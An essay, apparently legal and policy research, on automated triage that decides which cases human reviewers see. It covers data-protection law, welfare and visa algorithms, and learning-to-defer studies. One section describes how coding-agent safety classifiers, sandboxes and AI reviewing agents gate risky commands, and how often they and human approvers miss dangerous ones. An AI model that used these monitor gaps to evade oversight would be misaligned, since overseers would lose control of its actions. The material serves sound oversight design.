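The Court's concern about a gap in protection is also stronger when the agency bought its router from a vendor that keeps the scoring method secret, because the applicant is then in much the same position as OQ. If the agency built its own router, one organisation has all the information and can be made to provide it.

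Whether routing is a decision matters more when a person decides every case but examines some more closely than others. No refusal is then solely automated, so an applicant can rely on Article 22 only if the routing step itself counts as a decision.

### The Home Office's visa streams

The UK Home Office used such a system from 2015 to 2020. Its "streaming tool" rated visa applications green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high, based partly on the applicant's nationality. An official decided every application, but the rating affected how closely the official looked at it.

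David Bolt, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, told a parliamentary inquiry he was concerned that officials might rely too heavily on the tool and not decide each case on its merits. Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal campaign group, told The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice* that an official with a large daily target is not going to review applications in the green queue very closely. She thought the choice of queue made a difference to the outcome.

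The same inquiry found that the UK refused African applicants at twice the rate of those from any other part of the world. This doesn't measure the tool's effect, because the figure isn't broken down by colour rating and the Home Office was already sorting countries into categories before it automated the process. Applicants may also have differed in ways that legitimately affect a visa decision.

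But unequal scrutiny can produce unequal refusals even when the applicants don't differ. Suppose 10% of applications in both the red and green streams have a flaw that would justify refusal. If officials find 80% of the flaws in the red stream and 20% in the green, they refuse 8% of red applications and 2% of green ones. Anyone who used those refusals to update the tool would conclude that red applicants were four times as risky.

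Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged the tool in court, arguing that it was discriminatory by design and that the Home Office had not been open about it. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide any of them. It also denied breaking equality law. In August 2020, before the court heard the case, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool and review it. No judge ruled on its defence, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

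The defence might have succeeded under the test that the Court of Justice later adopted in SCHUFA. With the invented numbers above, officials refuse only 8% of red applications, so a red rating doesn't determine the outcome as a low credit score did in that case. The equality claim challenged the design of the router, so it did not depend on whether a rating was a decision. A rule that exposes people to more suspicion because of their nationality can be discriminatory whoever makes the final decision.

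A Dutch court came closer to ruling on this kind of system in 2020, in a case about SyRI, which the government used to look for welfare fraud. SyRI selected people for scrutiny by producing risk reports for officials to follow up. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report had no legal effect on a person but did affect her significantly. The court left open whether a report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It considered the report's effect when deciding whether the SyRI law violated the right to private life, and it ruled against the government.

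The SyRI court's view of significance is easier to apply to scrutiny than the SCHUFA test, because it does not depend on how often a report leads to a penalty. Being investigated is a burden in itself and can lead to something much worse. Palmiotto cites the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which an algorithm assessed risk but did not make the decisions. Thousands of families went into debt after accusations that followed from its assessments, and the government resigned in 2021.

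### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop it. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about eligibility for public benefits.

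Article 14 does not yet apply to these uses. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the application date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

When Article 14 does apply, it will fit a caseworker's review better than a routing threshold. A caseworker can disregard the model's answer on a file she is reviewing. Nobody at the housing agency can do that for the 80,000 unseen cases without opening them, although someone could still stop the whole system. A strict regulator might require that staff be able to pull any file they like, while a more lenient one might accept a manager who watches the overall figures. Neither reading sets a minimum number of files that people must review.

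Other parts of the AI Act are more relevant to the threshold. Providers must manage risks and declare how accurate their system is, and organisations must follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions specify a threshold of 90%, that limits the director's freedom to change it.

If a router scores applicants on their income and tenancy, its vendor probably couldn't avoid these duties by arguing that it only sorts files. The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, but not if they profile people, and this kind of scoring is profiling.

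A router built from rules that officials wrote by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Hildebrandt warned in Jotwell that AI laws limited to data-driven systems would leave such gaps. The tax offices in Baden-Württemberg, for example, say their risk management system uses no AI. Article 22, however, covers automated processing of any kind.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. This would make automation easier for lenders and insurers but would do little for a housing agency that has no contract with its applicants. EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that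 negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that the bill would narrow the general restriction on automated decisions to those that use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate other decisions as long as people can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*.

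The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The housing agency's unseen cases fit that definition because no one takes part in deciding them. The director did choose the 90% threshold, but on the natural reading that counts as making a rule, not as involvement in deciding a particular application.

The Act lets the secretary of state change this by making regulations on when human involvement counts as meaningful. Regulations could, for example, provide that setting a threshold and checking a sample of files is enough. The agency's unseen cases would then no longer count as solely automated, and applicants would lose the special right to ask for a human. Regulations could instead require someone to open each file.

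Regulators' guidance deals mostly with reviewers. EU data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer's involvement must be more than a "token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. Palmiotto reports that national courts and regulators have since also looked at reviewers' training, reporting lines and chains of approval. These tests help check whether a caseworker really decides the files she receives, but they don't address how the router selected those files.

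The EDPS went further in its 2025 paper on human oversight, though it says the paper is not a legal interpretation. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the process is automated and provide effective oversight. The ICO, the UK regulator, warns in *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* that partly automated decisions can carry similar risks to fully automated ones. Both documents would make it harder for an agency to argue that a decision isn't automated because a hurried caseworker was involved, but they don't include a way to decide whether 80% coverage is too high.

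The GDPR's data protection impact assessment is probably the existing duty that comes closest to covering the choice of threshold. An organisation must carry one out before it makes significant decisions based on a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people. The organisation has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks to the people concerned. Since the risks to housing applicants depend heavily on the threshold, a serious assessment would compare the errors expected at several settings. Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight would also require an agency to justify the system publicly before using it.

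The assessment doesn't stop the agency from changing the threshold later. If the director raised coverage from 80% to 92%, 12,000 more applicants a year would get no caseworker. The GDPR requires a review when the risk changes, and this increase would seem to count as a change. But the agency itself judges whether the risk has changed, and the GDPR doesn't require it to publish the assessment or the review.

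## What do reviewers add to the cases that reach them?

People who worry about unseen cases often want the router to refer more of them, which gives reviewers control over the outcomes only if they examine the cases properly and would sometimes decide them differently from the machine. One recent test of whether reviewers do this comes from software development.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

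A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, for example to install a package or delete a folder. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user to approve each risky command. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks the commands instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

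Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two arrangements. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

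| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, the testers would have caught six dangerous commands beyond the 937 the classifier caught. If the testers had had the final say on every command the classifier blocked, and had decided as they did in the study, 800 dangerous commands would have run. A real user would probably do better, since she would see few such prompts and each would come with a warning. Still, letting a human overrule a good classifier can make a system less safe.

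Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. A developer working on her own project has more to lose and a better idea of which commands are normal there, so she might catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 89% also doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic gives no figure for safe commands blocked by mistake. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that approving constant prompts wears people out, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the classifier still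 lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit their work.

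### Which questions deserve a person?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The planted commands showed that users also approve dangerous ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users judge plans well, because nobody in the study planted a bad plan to test whether users would notice it.

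Even so, the contrast suggests that people add more when the question depends on information they have and the machine lacks. The user knows what she wants built, while the agent has to infer it from her instructions. Whether a command will wipe a database is a technical question that a classifier can often answer at least as well as she can. The housing agency could likewise ask caseworkers whether an applicant's account of her hardship is believable, instead of having them check the model's arithmetic on payslips.

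People who get too many prompts also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A strict router can therefore lead to less human review than a lenient one if users can turn it off. Caseworkers usually can't turn it off, but they can sign files faster when they get too many.

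### Three actions in 10,000

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. It needs approval to do anything outside. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use:

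| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts. If the reviewing agent judged them all correctly, a user who clicked "approve" every time would have been right 99% of the time, which helps explain how users get into the habit of doing so. With Auto-review, the user gets three prompts, so coverage is 99.97%. Trębacz and colleagues say the proportions vary with the kind of work and the user's sandbox setup.

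The sandbox settles most of the actions, 9,280 of them, before they reach the reviewing agent, so whoever sets the sandbox's boundary affects more actions than whoever writes the reviewing agent's policy. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, individual users can write their own policy, but an employer's version takes precedence. A user can also ask Codex to retry an action that the reviewing agent refused, but the agent checks it again and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. A developer at a large company may therefore be the only person who sees a request and still be unable to approve it.

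Many users will never change these settings, so the vendor's default determines their coverage. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

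### Do people or machines choose the cases better?

Letting reviewers choose which cases to take would give them more control. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* with 449 online workers and an image-recognition model. Each worker had to label 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
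|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose which images to pass to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI chooses which images to pass to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed an image to a person when its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Any threshold between 65% and 81% gave at least 84% correct, so small errors in setting it would not have mattered much. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought the combined result below what the AI achieved alone.

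People chose badly because they didn't know which images they would get wrong. In a second experiment with 453 workers, Fügener and colleagues asked people how certain they were about each image. They advised one group to pass every image they weren't fully certain about to the AI, and for another group they passed these images automatically. The share of images passed to the AI rose from 13% to about 34%, so people were willing to use it. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic passing, about what the AI achieves alone. On the hardest images, people's certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after each image didn't help either.

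The people in that group labelled all 100 images without knowing that an AI might have referred them, and the researchers afterwards calculated that the combined result would have been 87%. The figure therefore measures how well the AI selected images, but not how people behave when an AI sends them work.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, filled that gap with 196 participants and a router that had learned from earlier answers which images people tend to label correctly. People labelled 84.5% of the referred images correctly when they knew about the referral and 83.7% when they didn't, while those given random images got 67.1% right. The router sent people images that suited them rather than making them better at the task. The AI would have labelled only 60% of those images correctly. Together, people and the AI reached 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the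 AI alone. These figures imply that the router referred about 17% of the images.

For the housing agency, this evidence counts against letting caseworkers choose files by how confident they feel, but not against letting them pull a file for other reasons, such as a complaint from a tenants' group. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose some control when the AI decides what to pass on. In their experiment, people and the AI together labelled more images correctly when the AI made that choice.

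### How a referral affects the reviewer

Standard learning to defer assumes that people decide a referred case as they would without a machine. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They showed 198 people 80 images that a router had deferred and asked whether an animal was present. Each image came with no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the deferral message and the prediction.

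When people got no message from the AI, they were right 58.4% of the time. This rose to 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing them the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. On images the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time.

Bondi and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to other tasks, and later experiments support that doubt. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, telling people about the referral made no difference. One possible reason is that the router sent people images they found fairly easy, so concentrating harder helped less.

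Among doctors and other clinicians, a message about deferral seems to have done some harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. They then treated six more with an AI that either gave a prediction for every condition or withheld the predictions likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you". For the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead, the results were:

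| | No AI | AI shows its prediction | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring avoided the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the AI gave no prediction about pneumonia, some clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed they knew this didn't follow. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise, although it's not obvious why tiredness would increase missed treatments but not unneeded ones.

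At the housing agency, a note saying "the model was unsure" might similarly make caseworkers refuse more applications or grant more. The agency would have to test this by putting the note on only some of the referred files. The reviewer accuracy in a router's formula should come from people working under the same conditions as the agency's caseworkers, not from decisions made before there was a router.

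### When more referrals make a system less safe

A router also affects reviewers through the number of cases it sends. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them risky enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. A language model scores the risk of each action, and those that score above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer who gets tired. After n reviews, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

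r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do before her attention slips. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but her catch rate falls to half by the 50th and to one in five from the 65th onwards. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions skip review, but she approves more of the ones she sees.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
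|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, referring everything is less safe than referring about two-thirds. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

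Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that users catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands they see as prompts become more frequent, though the share starts at 17%, not 100%. Suppose a router made prompts rare enough to raise that share from 5% to 17%. If the experiment's figures are taken at face value, the router could let seven in ten dangerous commands run without review, and users would still catch as many as before.

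Caseworkers would probably tire more slowly than this, because reading files is their job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone trying to do other work. But even a small decline can matter. In the five-band example, a drop of 1.5 percentage points cancelled the benefit of doubling the caseload.

Reviewing everything can also reduce accuracy for reasons other than fatigue. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true after showing them an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. When the AI was confident, people spent up to 40% less time on the statement, but they still overruled it often enough to do worse than it would have done alone, because they were too confident in their own conclusions.

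People who judged every statement with the AI's help were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would rise to 75.1% if people judged only the statements the AI was unsure about, those to which it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, leaving the rest to the AI. A second experiment with new participants came close to this prediction.

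The AI in those experiments was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division of work still referred some statements to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. On a task like this one, reviewers may soon add almost nothing to accuracy. An agency would then need another reason to keep them, such as giving applicants someone to talk to.

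### What the referred cases cannot show

Reviewers who work with a router every day may still not notice when it is working badly, because they see only the cases it refers, and these are a very unusual sample. In Bondi and colleagues' collection of about 150,000 test images, the router deferred 1,297. The AI was right on 57.7% of those and on 97.8% of the rest. A reviewer who judged the AI by the images she received would think it was little better than guessing.

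She would also be wrong about where the AI makes most of its mistakes. It made roughly 550 errors on the deferred images and 3,300 on the others, so about six in seven of its errors were on images that no reviewer would have seen.

The sample can also mislead reviewers about themselves. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who received referred images rated their own ability at the task higher than those who received random ones, whether or not they knew about the referral. A caseworker whose router sends her only the files she handles well could come to think she would do as well on all of them.

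If caseworkers agree with the model on nearly every file just inside the range for referral, the threshold is probably set so that the agency refers too many. They couldn't tell from the referred files if it were referring too few. OpenAI's documentation sensibly advises users who get too many mundane requests to widen what the sandbox allows. But no request appears when the sandbox allows something it shouldn't, so the user learns of it only if something breaks. Reviewers' feedback therefore adds to the pressure the backlog already puts on the housing director to raise coverage.

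Auditing a random sample of unseen cases would correct this bias, but only if the auditors can recognise the machine's mistakes. Bondi and colleagues' participants were right on only about half of the deferred images that the AI had got wrong when they didn't see its prediction. Anthropic's testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If an auditor tends to make the same mistakes as the machine, she will report fewer errors than there are. The Serengeti project got its reference answers by having several volunteers label each image independently until they agreed. The housing agency could similarly have several caseworkers read each file in a small random sample without seeing the model's answer, and phone the applicant if they disagreed.

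## How far can people control a rule that was learned?

The housing director chooses the costs, review budget and threshold, but a learned router uses past cases to determine which applicants her caseworkers see. Its selections can differ from what she wanted if the records were incomplete, the training method did not achieve its objective, or the applications changed after training. Each of these problems has partial remedies, most of which require people to read files that the router would not have sent them.

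### Records of past decisions

Standard learning to defer needs a human answer for every training case, which few organisations have. Leitão and colleagues point out that it also needs correct answers that don't depend on the humans whose accuracy the router is estimating, and that for a team it needs every member's answer on every case. If ten fraud analysts all review each purchase, they get through a tenth as many as they would if they split the work.

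Engineers can fill the gaps by training a second model to imitate the reviewers, as Mozannar and Sontag suggested. This works only if the cases without a human answer resemble the cases with one, and they rarely do once a router has chosen what people see. Leitão and colleagues conclude that an organisation can't improve a deferral system it already runs by using learning to defer. It also can't retrain a learned router on the records that the router produces.

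The housing agency's archive shows how large the bias can be. With the 90% cutoff, the machine settles 20,000 part-year tenancies and gets 1,200 of them wrong. If appeals reveal one error in twenty, as in the earlier example, the archive records only 60 of those errors. If engineers treat every unchallenged decision as right, the machine appears 99.7% accurate on these files, when it is actually 94% accurate.

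Caseworkers would get 98% of them right. A router trained on this archive would therefore estimate that review makes the decisions 1.7 points less accurate, when review would actually make them 4 points more accurate. The router would leave all 20,000 files with the machine.

The agency can correct this by sending a random sample of the files to people. If caseworkers read 400 randomly chosen part-year tenancies, they should find about 24 machine errors, compared with the one they would expect from the archive. This would use 2% of the agency's review capacity. If they instead read the 400 files with the lowest confidence scores, the agency would learn little about the other 19,600.

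Someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a supervisor labelled the training files and always refused applicants who paid their rent in cash. Caseworkers who accept a landlord's receipt would then look inaccurate on those files, and the router would learn to leave such cases with a model that has also learned to refuse these applicants. The director won't discover this by checking accuracy, because accuracy is measured against the supervisor's answers too. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) offers a training method for data with several conflicting labels and no agreed answer. An agency that used it wouldn't have to choose one person to set the right answers, but it would still be treating the labellers' views as the truth.

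The learned rule also depends on whose answers are on record. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, used images of mouse bone labelled by eight experts, most of whom were similarly accurate. A simple router favoured one expert when all the labels were available and a different one when 70% were missing.

Their own method infers the missing labels during training. They tested it on photographs with two simulated experts, again with 70% of the labels missing. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the system was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a method that ignored the missing labels and 75.4% when no labels were missing. But the researchers deleted labels at random. In a working office, which labels are missing depends on the old router's choices, so the method might work less well there.

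### Training that misses its target

Even with perfect records, training can produce a router that refers too many cases or too few. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, using artificial tasks for which they knew the best rule. One task had ten possible answers and four simulated experts. In 60% of cases the model could only guess, so it was right 10% of the time, while the best expert was right 93% of the time. In the other 40% the model was almost always right, and each expert was right only 5% of the time. Referring a case carried no penalty, so the best rule was to leave the 40% to the model and refer the rest.

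A second task had two experts and a best coverage of 85%. These are the results for four of the training methods:

| Training method | Coverage when 40% is best | Coverage when 85% is best |
|---|---|---|
| Additive cross-entropy | 24.1% | 12.8% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 33.0% | 85.0% |
| Mao and colleagues' 2025 loss | 32.4% | 100% |
| Montreuil and colleagues' method | 39.7% | 84.9% |

Additive cross-entropy extends Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss to several experts. In the first task, the system trained with it sent the experts about 16% of all cases when it should have left them to the model. The experts were wrong about nearly all of those cases, which explains almost all of the gap between the system's accuracy of 80.8% and the 95.7% it could have reached.

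The trouble comes from the way this loss counts experts. For each training case, it rewards the model for favouring the right answer, and again for favouring each expert who was right. A case that three experts got right therefore has four times the weight of a case that none got right. In this task, about two experts on average were right on each case that belonged with people, and hardly any were right on the rest. Cases that belonged with people made up 60% of the data but about 79% of the total weight. The model was too simple to fit every case, so training favoured those with more weight, and the router sent cases to people too often.

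Asymmetric softmax doesn't multiply the weight this way, but it ties the model's scores for the possible answers to its estimates of the experts. Errors in the estimates of four experts can therefore distort the comparison between keeping a case and referring it. Montreuil and colleagues consider the 33% coverage consistent with this explanation.

In the second task, the system trained with additive cross-entropy referred 87% of cases and the one trained with the loss from Mao and colleagues referred none, although the data and the stated costs were the same. An engineer who chose between those two losses would have decided who handled most of the cases, probably while thinking of it as a technical matter.

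Montreuil and colleagues' method estimates the model's accuracy and each expert's accuracy separately, then compares them. It came very close to the best coverage in both tasks, though the researchers had designed each task to expose a weakness in a rival method. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that, with both human and simulated labellers, two common loss functions made the model itself less accurate as the number of experts grew.

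A director who wants a particular coverage can ask engineers to train for it. One common way is to add to the loss a penalty that grows as coverage moves away from the target. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a target of 20%. Coverage was 0% with a penalty weight of 1 and 100% with a weight of 50. They searched between those weights, but training never settled on the target.

Their alternative sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that the model and each expert may decide. In each round of training, the method estimates who should decide each case. It then makes the smallest changes to those assignments that bring every share within its limits, and trains the router to reproduce the adjusted assignments.

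In a test on tissue images with three experts, the system was set to decide 25% of cases itself, and it decided 24% to 25% of new images. When the researchers didn't limit the experts' shares, the most accurate expert received 46% of all the images. Giving the experts roughly equal shares reduced the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. That reduction may be acceptable, because the system would only reach 97.4% if the best expert stayed as accurate with a much heavier workload.

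With two experts and a target of 50%, coverage on new images was 54% to 55%. At the housing agency, an overshoot of five points would leave 5,000 more applicants a year without a caseworker. The agency should therefore measure coverage on applications that the engineers didn't use for training before it starts using the router.

### A fixed threshold and changing applications

Suppose the agency launches its router with a 90% confidence cutoff, and a recession then leaves 20,000 applicants with a recent job change instead of steady work.

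| Kind of application | Before | After | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over who lives in the household | 5,000 | 5,000 | Caseworker |
| Recent change of job | 5,000 | 25,000 | Caseworker |
| Income earned abroad | 10,000 | 10,000 | Caseworker |
| Tenancy for part of the year | 20,000 | 20,000 | Machine |
| Steady job and tenancy | 60,000 | 40,000 | Machine |
| **Deferral rate** | **20%** | **40%** | |

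The deferral rate has doubled, although nobody changed the model or the cutoff. If the agency hires enough caseworkers to handle 40,000 files as accurately as before, it makes 8,300 errors a year. If it lowers the cutoff until caseworkers get only 20,000 files again, the machine decides 20,000 of the job-change files instead, and errors rise to 10,700 a year. If the director does nothing, the files pile up or caseworkers spend half as long on each.

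She would notice that backlog, but she would have no such warning if the machine became less accurate while its confidence stayed high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images under conditions increasingly unlike their training data. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy at first. The improvement gradually disappeared as conditions moved further from the training data, and for the most overconfident models, setting those predictions aside lowered accuracy. Confidence failed in the same way in the earlier tests with film ratings.

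One safeguard is to rely less on the score when a case looks unfamiliar. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proposes a rule for environmental models that may underestimate their risk of error on a new river. The rule measures how far each case lies from the training data. If a case lies farther out than 95% of the training cases did, the system treats the chance of an error as at least one half, which will usually send the case to a person. The rule needs no new labels, so it can be used from the first day.

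At the housing agency, this rule might catch a new type of tenancy contract. But it would miss the change in the law on overtime pay, because salaried applicants' files would look the same as before. The paper acknowledges that the rule does not cover changes of this kind.

The agency could also watch the machine's answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports on what happens when the mix of right answers changes but the inputs and the model's confidence do not. Every check based on confidence missed the change, but a simple statistical test on the proportions of the model's answers detected it in 95% to 99% of cases. The agency could use such a test every week, at almost no cost, to compare the share of refusals with the share at launch. This test would also miss the overtime change, since the same files would still get the same answers. To find that change, someone would have to work out the right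 answer for a fresh sample of unseen cases.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a test of whether the average error since launch has risen too far above its original level. This average can be slow to change. If the machine gets 2% of cases wrong for ten months and 8% for the next two, the average for the year is only 3%.

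A router can also keep learning from its reviewers. The deliberately pessimistic algorithm from Saketos and colleagues first assumes that the machine's accuracy is zero, then uses the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the experts' answers. Suppose it will handle 100,000 applications, and the machine was right in 48 of the first 50 that experts checked at a given level of confidence. By the paper's formula, the algorithm would treat the machine as about 66% accurate at that level. If the machine was right in 960 of 1,000, the algorithm would treat it as about 92% accurate.

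This approach hands cases to the machine gradually, and the agency needs no archive to begin. But the guarantees hold only if the machine's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. If the overtime law changed after 1,000 good results, those results would keep the estimate high, and the router might refer too few new cases to bring it down. The agency would therefore still need its random sample.

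### Choosing a threshold to meet an error limit

The director can set a limit on errors among unseen cases before choosing a cutoff, then test which cutoffs meet it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for this. Engineers take a sample of cases with known answers, rank them by the model's confidence and try a cutoff. They count the errors among the cases above it and calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. If that rate is under the limit, they try a looser cutoff. Otherwise, they try a stricter one.

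Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a standard set of small photographs. They used about 5,000 of them to choose the cutoffs and required 99.9% confidence that each error limit would hold. When the model classified every photograph, it got about 6.5% wrong. With a 1% error limit, it classified 79% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it classified 96%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a more general method that assumes each cutoff is unsafe until the data show otherwise. One version starts with the strictest cutoff, moves to looser ones and stops at the first that fails. Suppose the housing agency wants to be 95% confident that no more than 3% of unseen cases are wrong. Its auditors work out the right answer for 2,000 applications drawn at random:

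| Cutoff | Files the machine would settle | Errors among them | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 0.1% |
| 95% | 1,200 | 24 (2.0%) | 2% |
| 92% | 1,400 | 34 (2.4%) | 12% |
| 90% | 1,600 | 48 (3.0%) | not tested |

A cutoff passes if the chance in the last column is 5% or less. The 95% cutoff passes, so the machine may settle 60% of applications. The 92% cutoff fails, and testing stops there. Its observed error rate is below 3%, but luck could easily explain that result.

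If the auditors had checked 4,000 files and found errors at the same rates, the chance for the 92% cutoff would have been about 4%, so the cutoff would have passed and coverage could have risen to 70%. The agency's spending on audits therefore affects how many applicants go without a caseworker, and in this example more auditing would have justified raising that number.

The 3% limit applies to unseen cases as a whole, so the error rate could be much higher for the self-employed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to enforce several limits at once. The agency could set separate limits for wrong refusals and wrong grants, or for different groups, if it had enough audited files for each.

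The 95% cutoff also sends 40,000 files a year to caseworkers, who can review only 20,000. No cutoff satisfies both the error limit and the limit on reviews. Under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, the system then doesn't qualify to decide cases on its own, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

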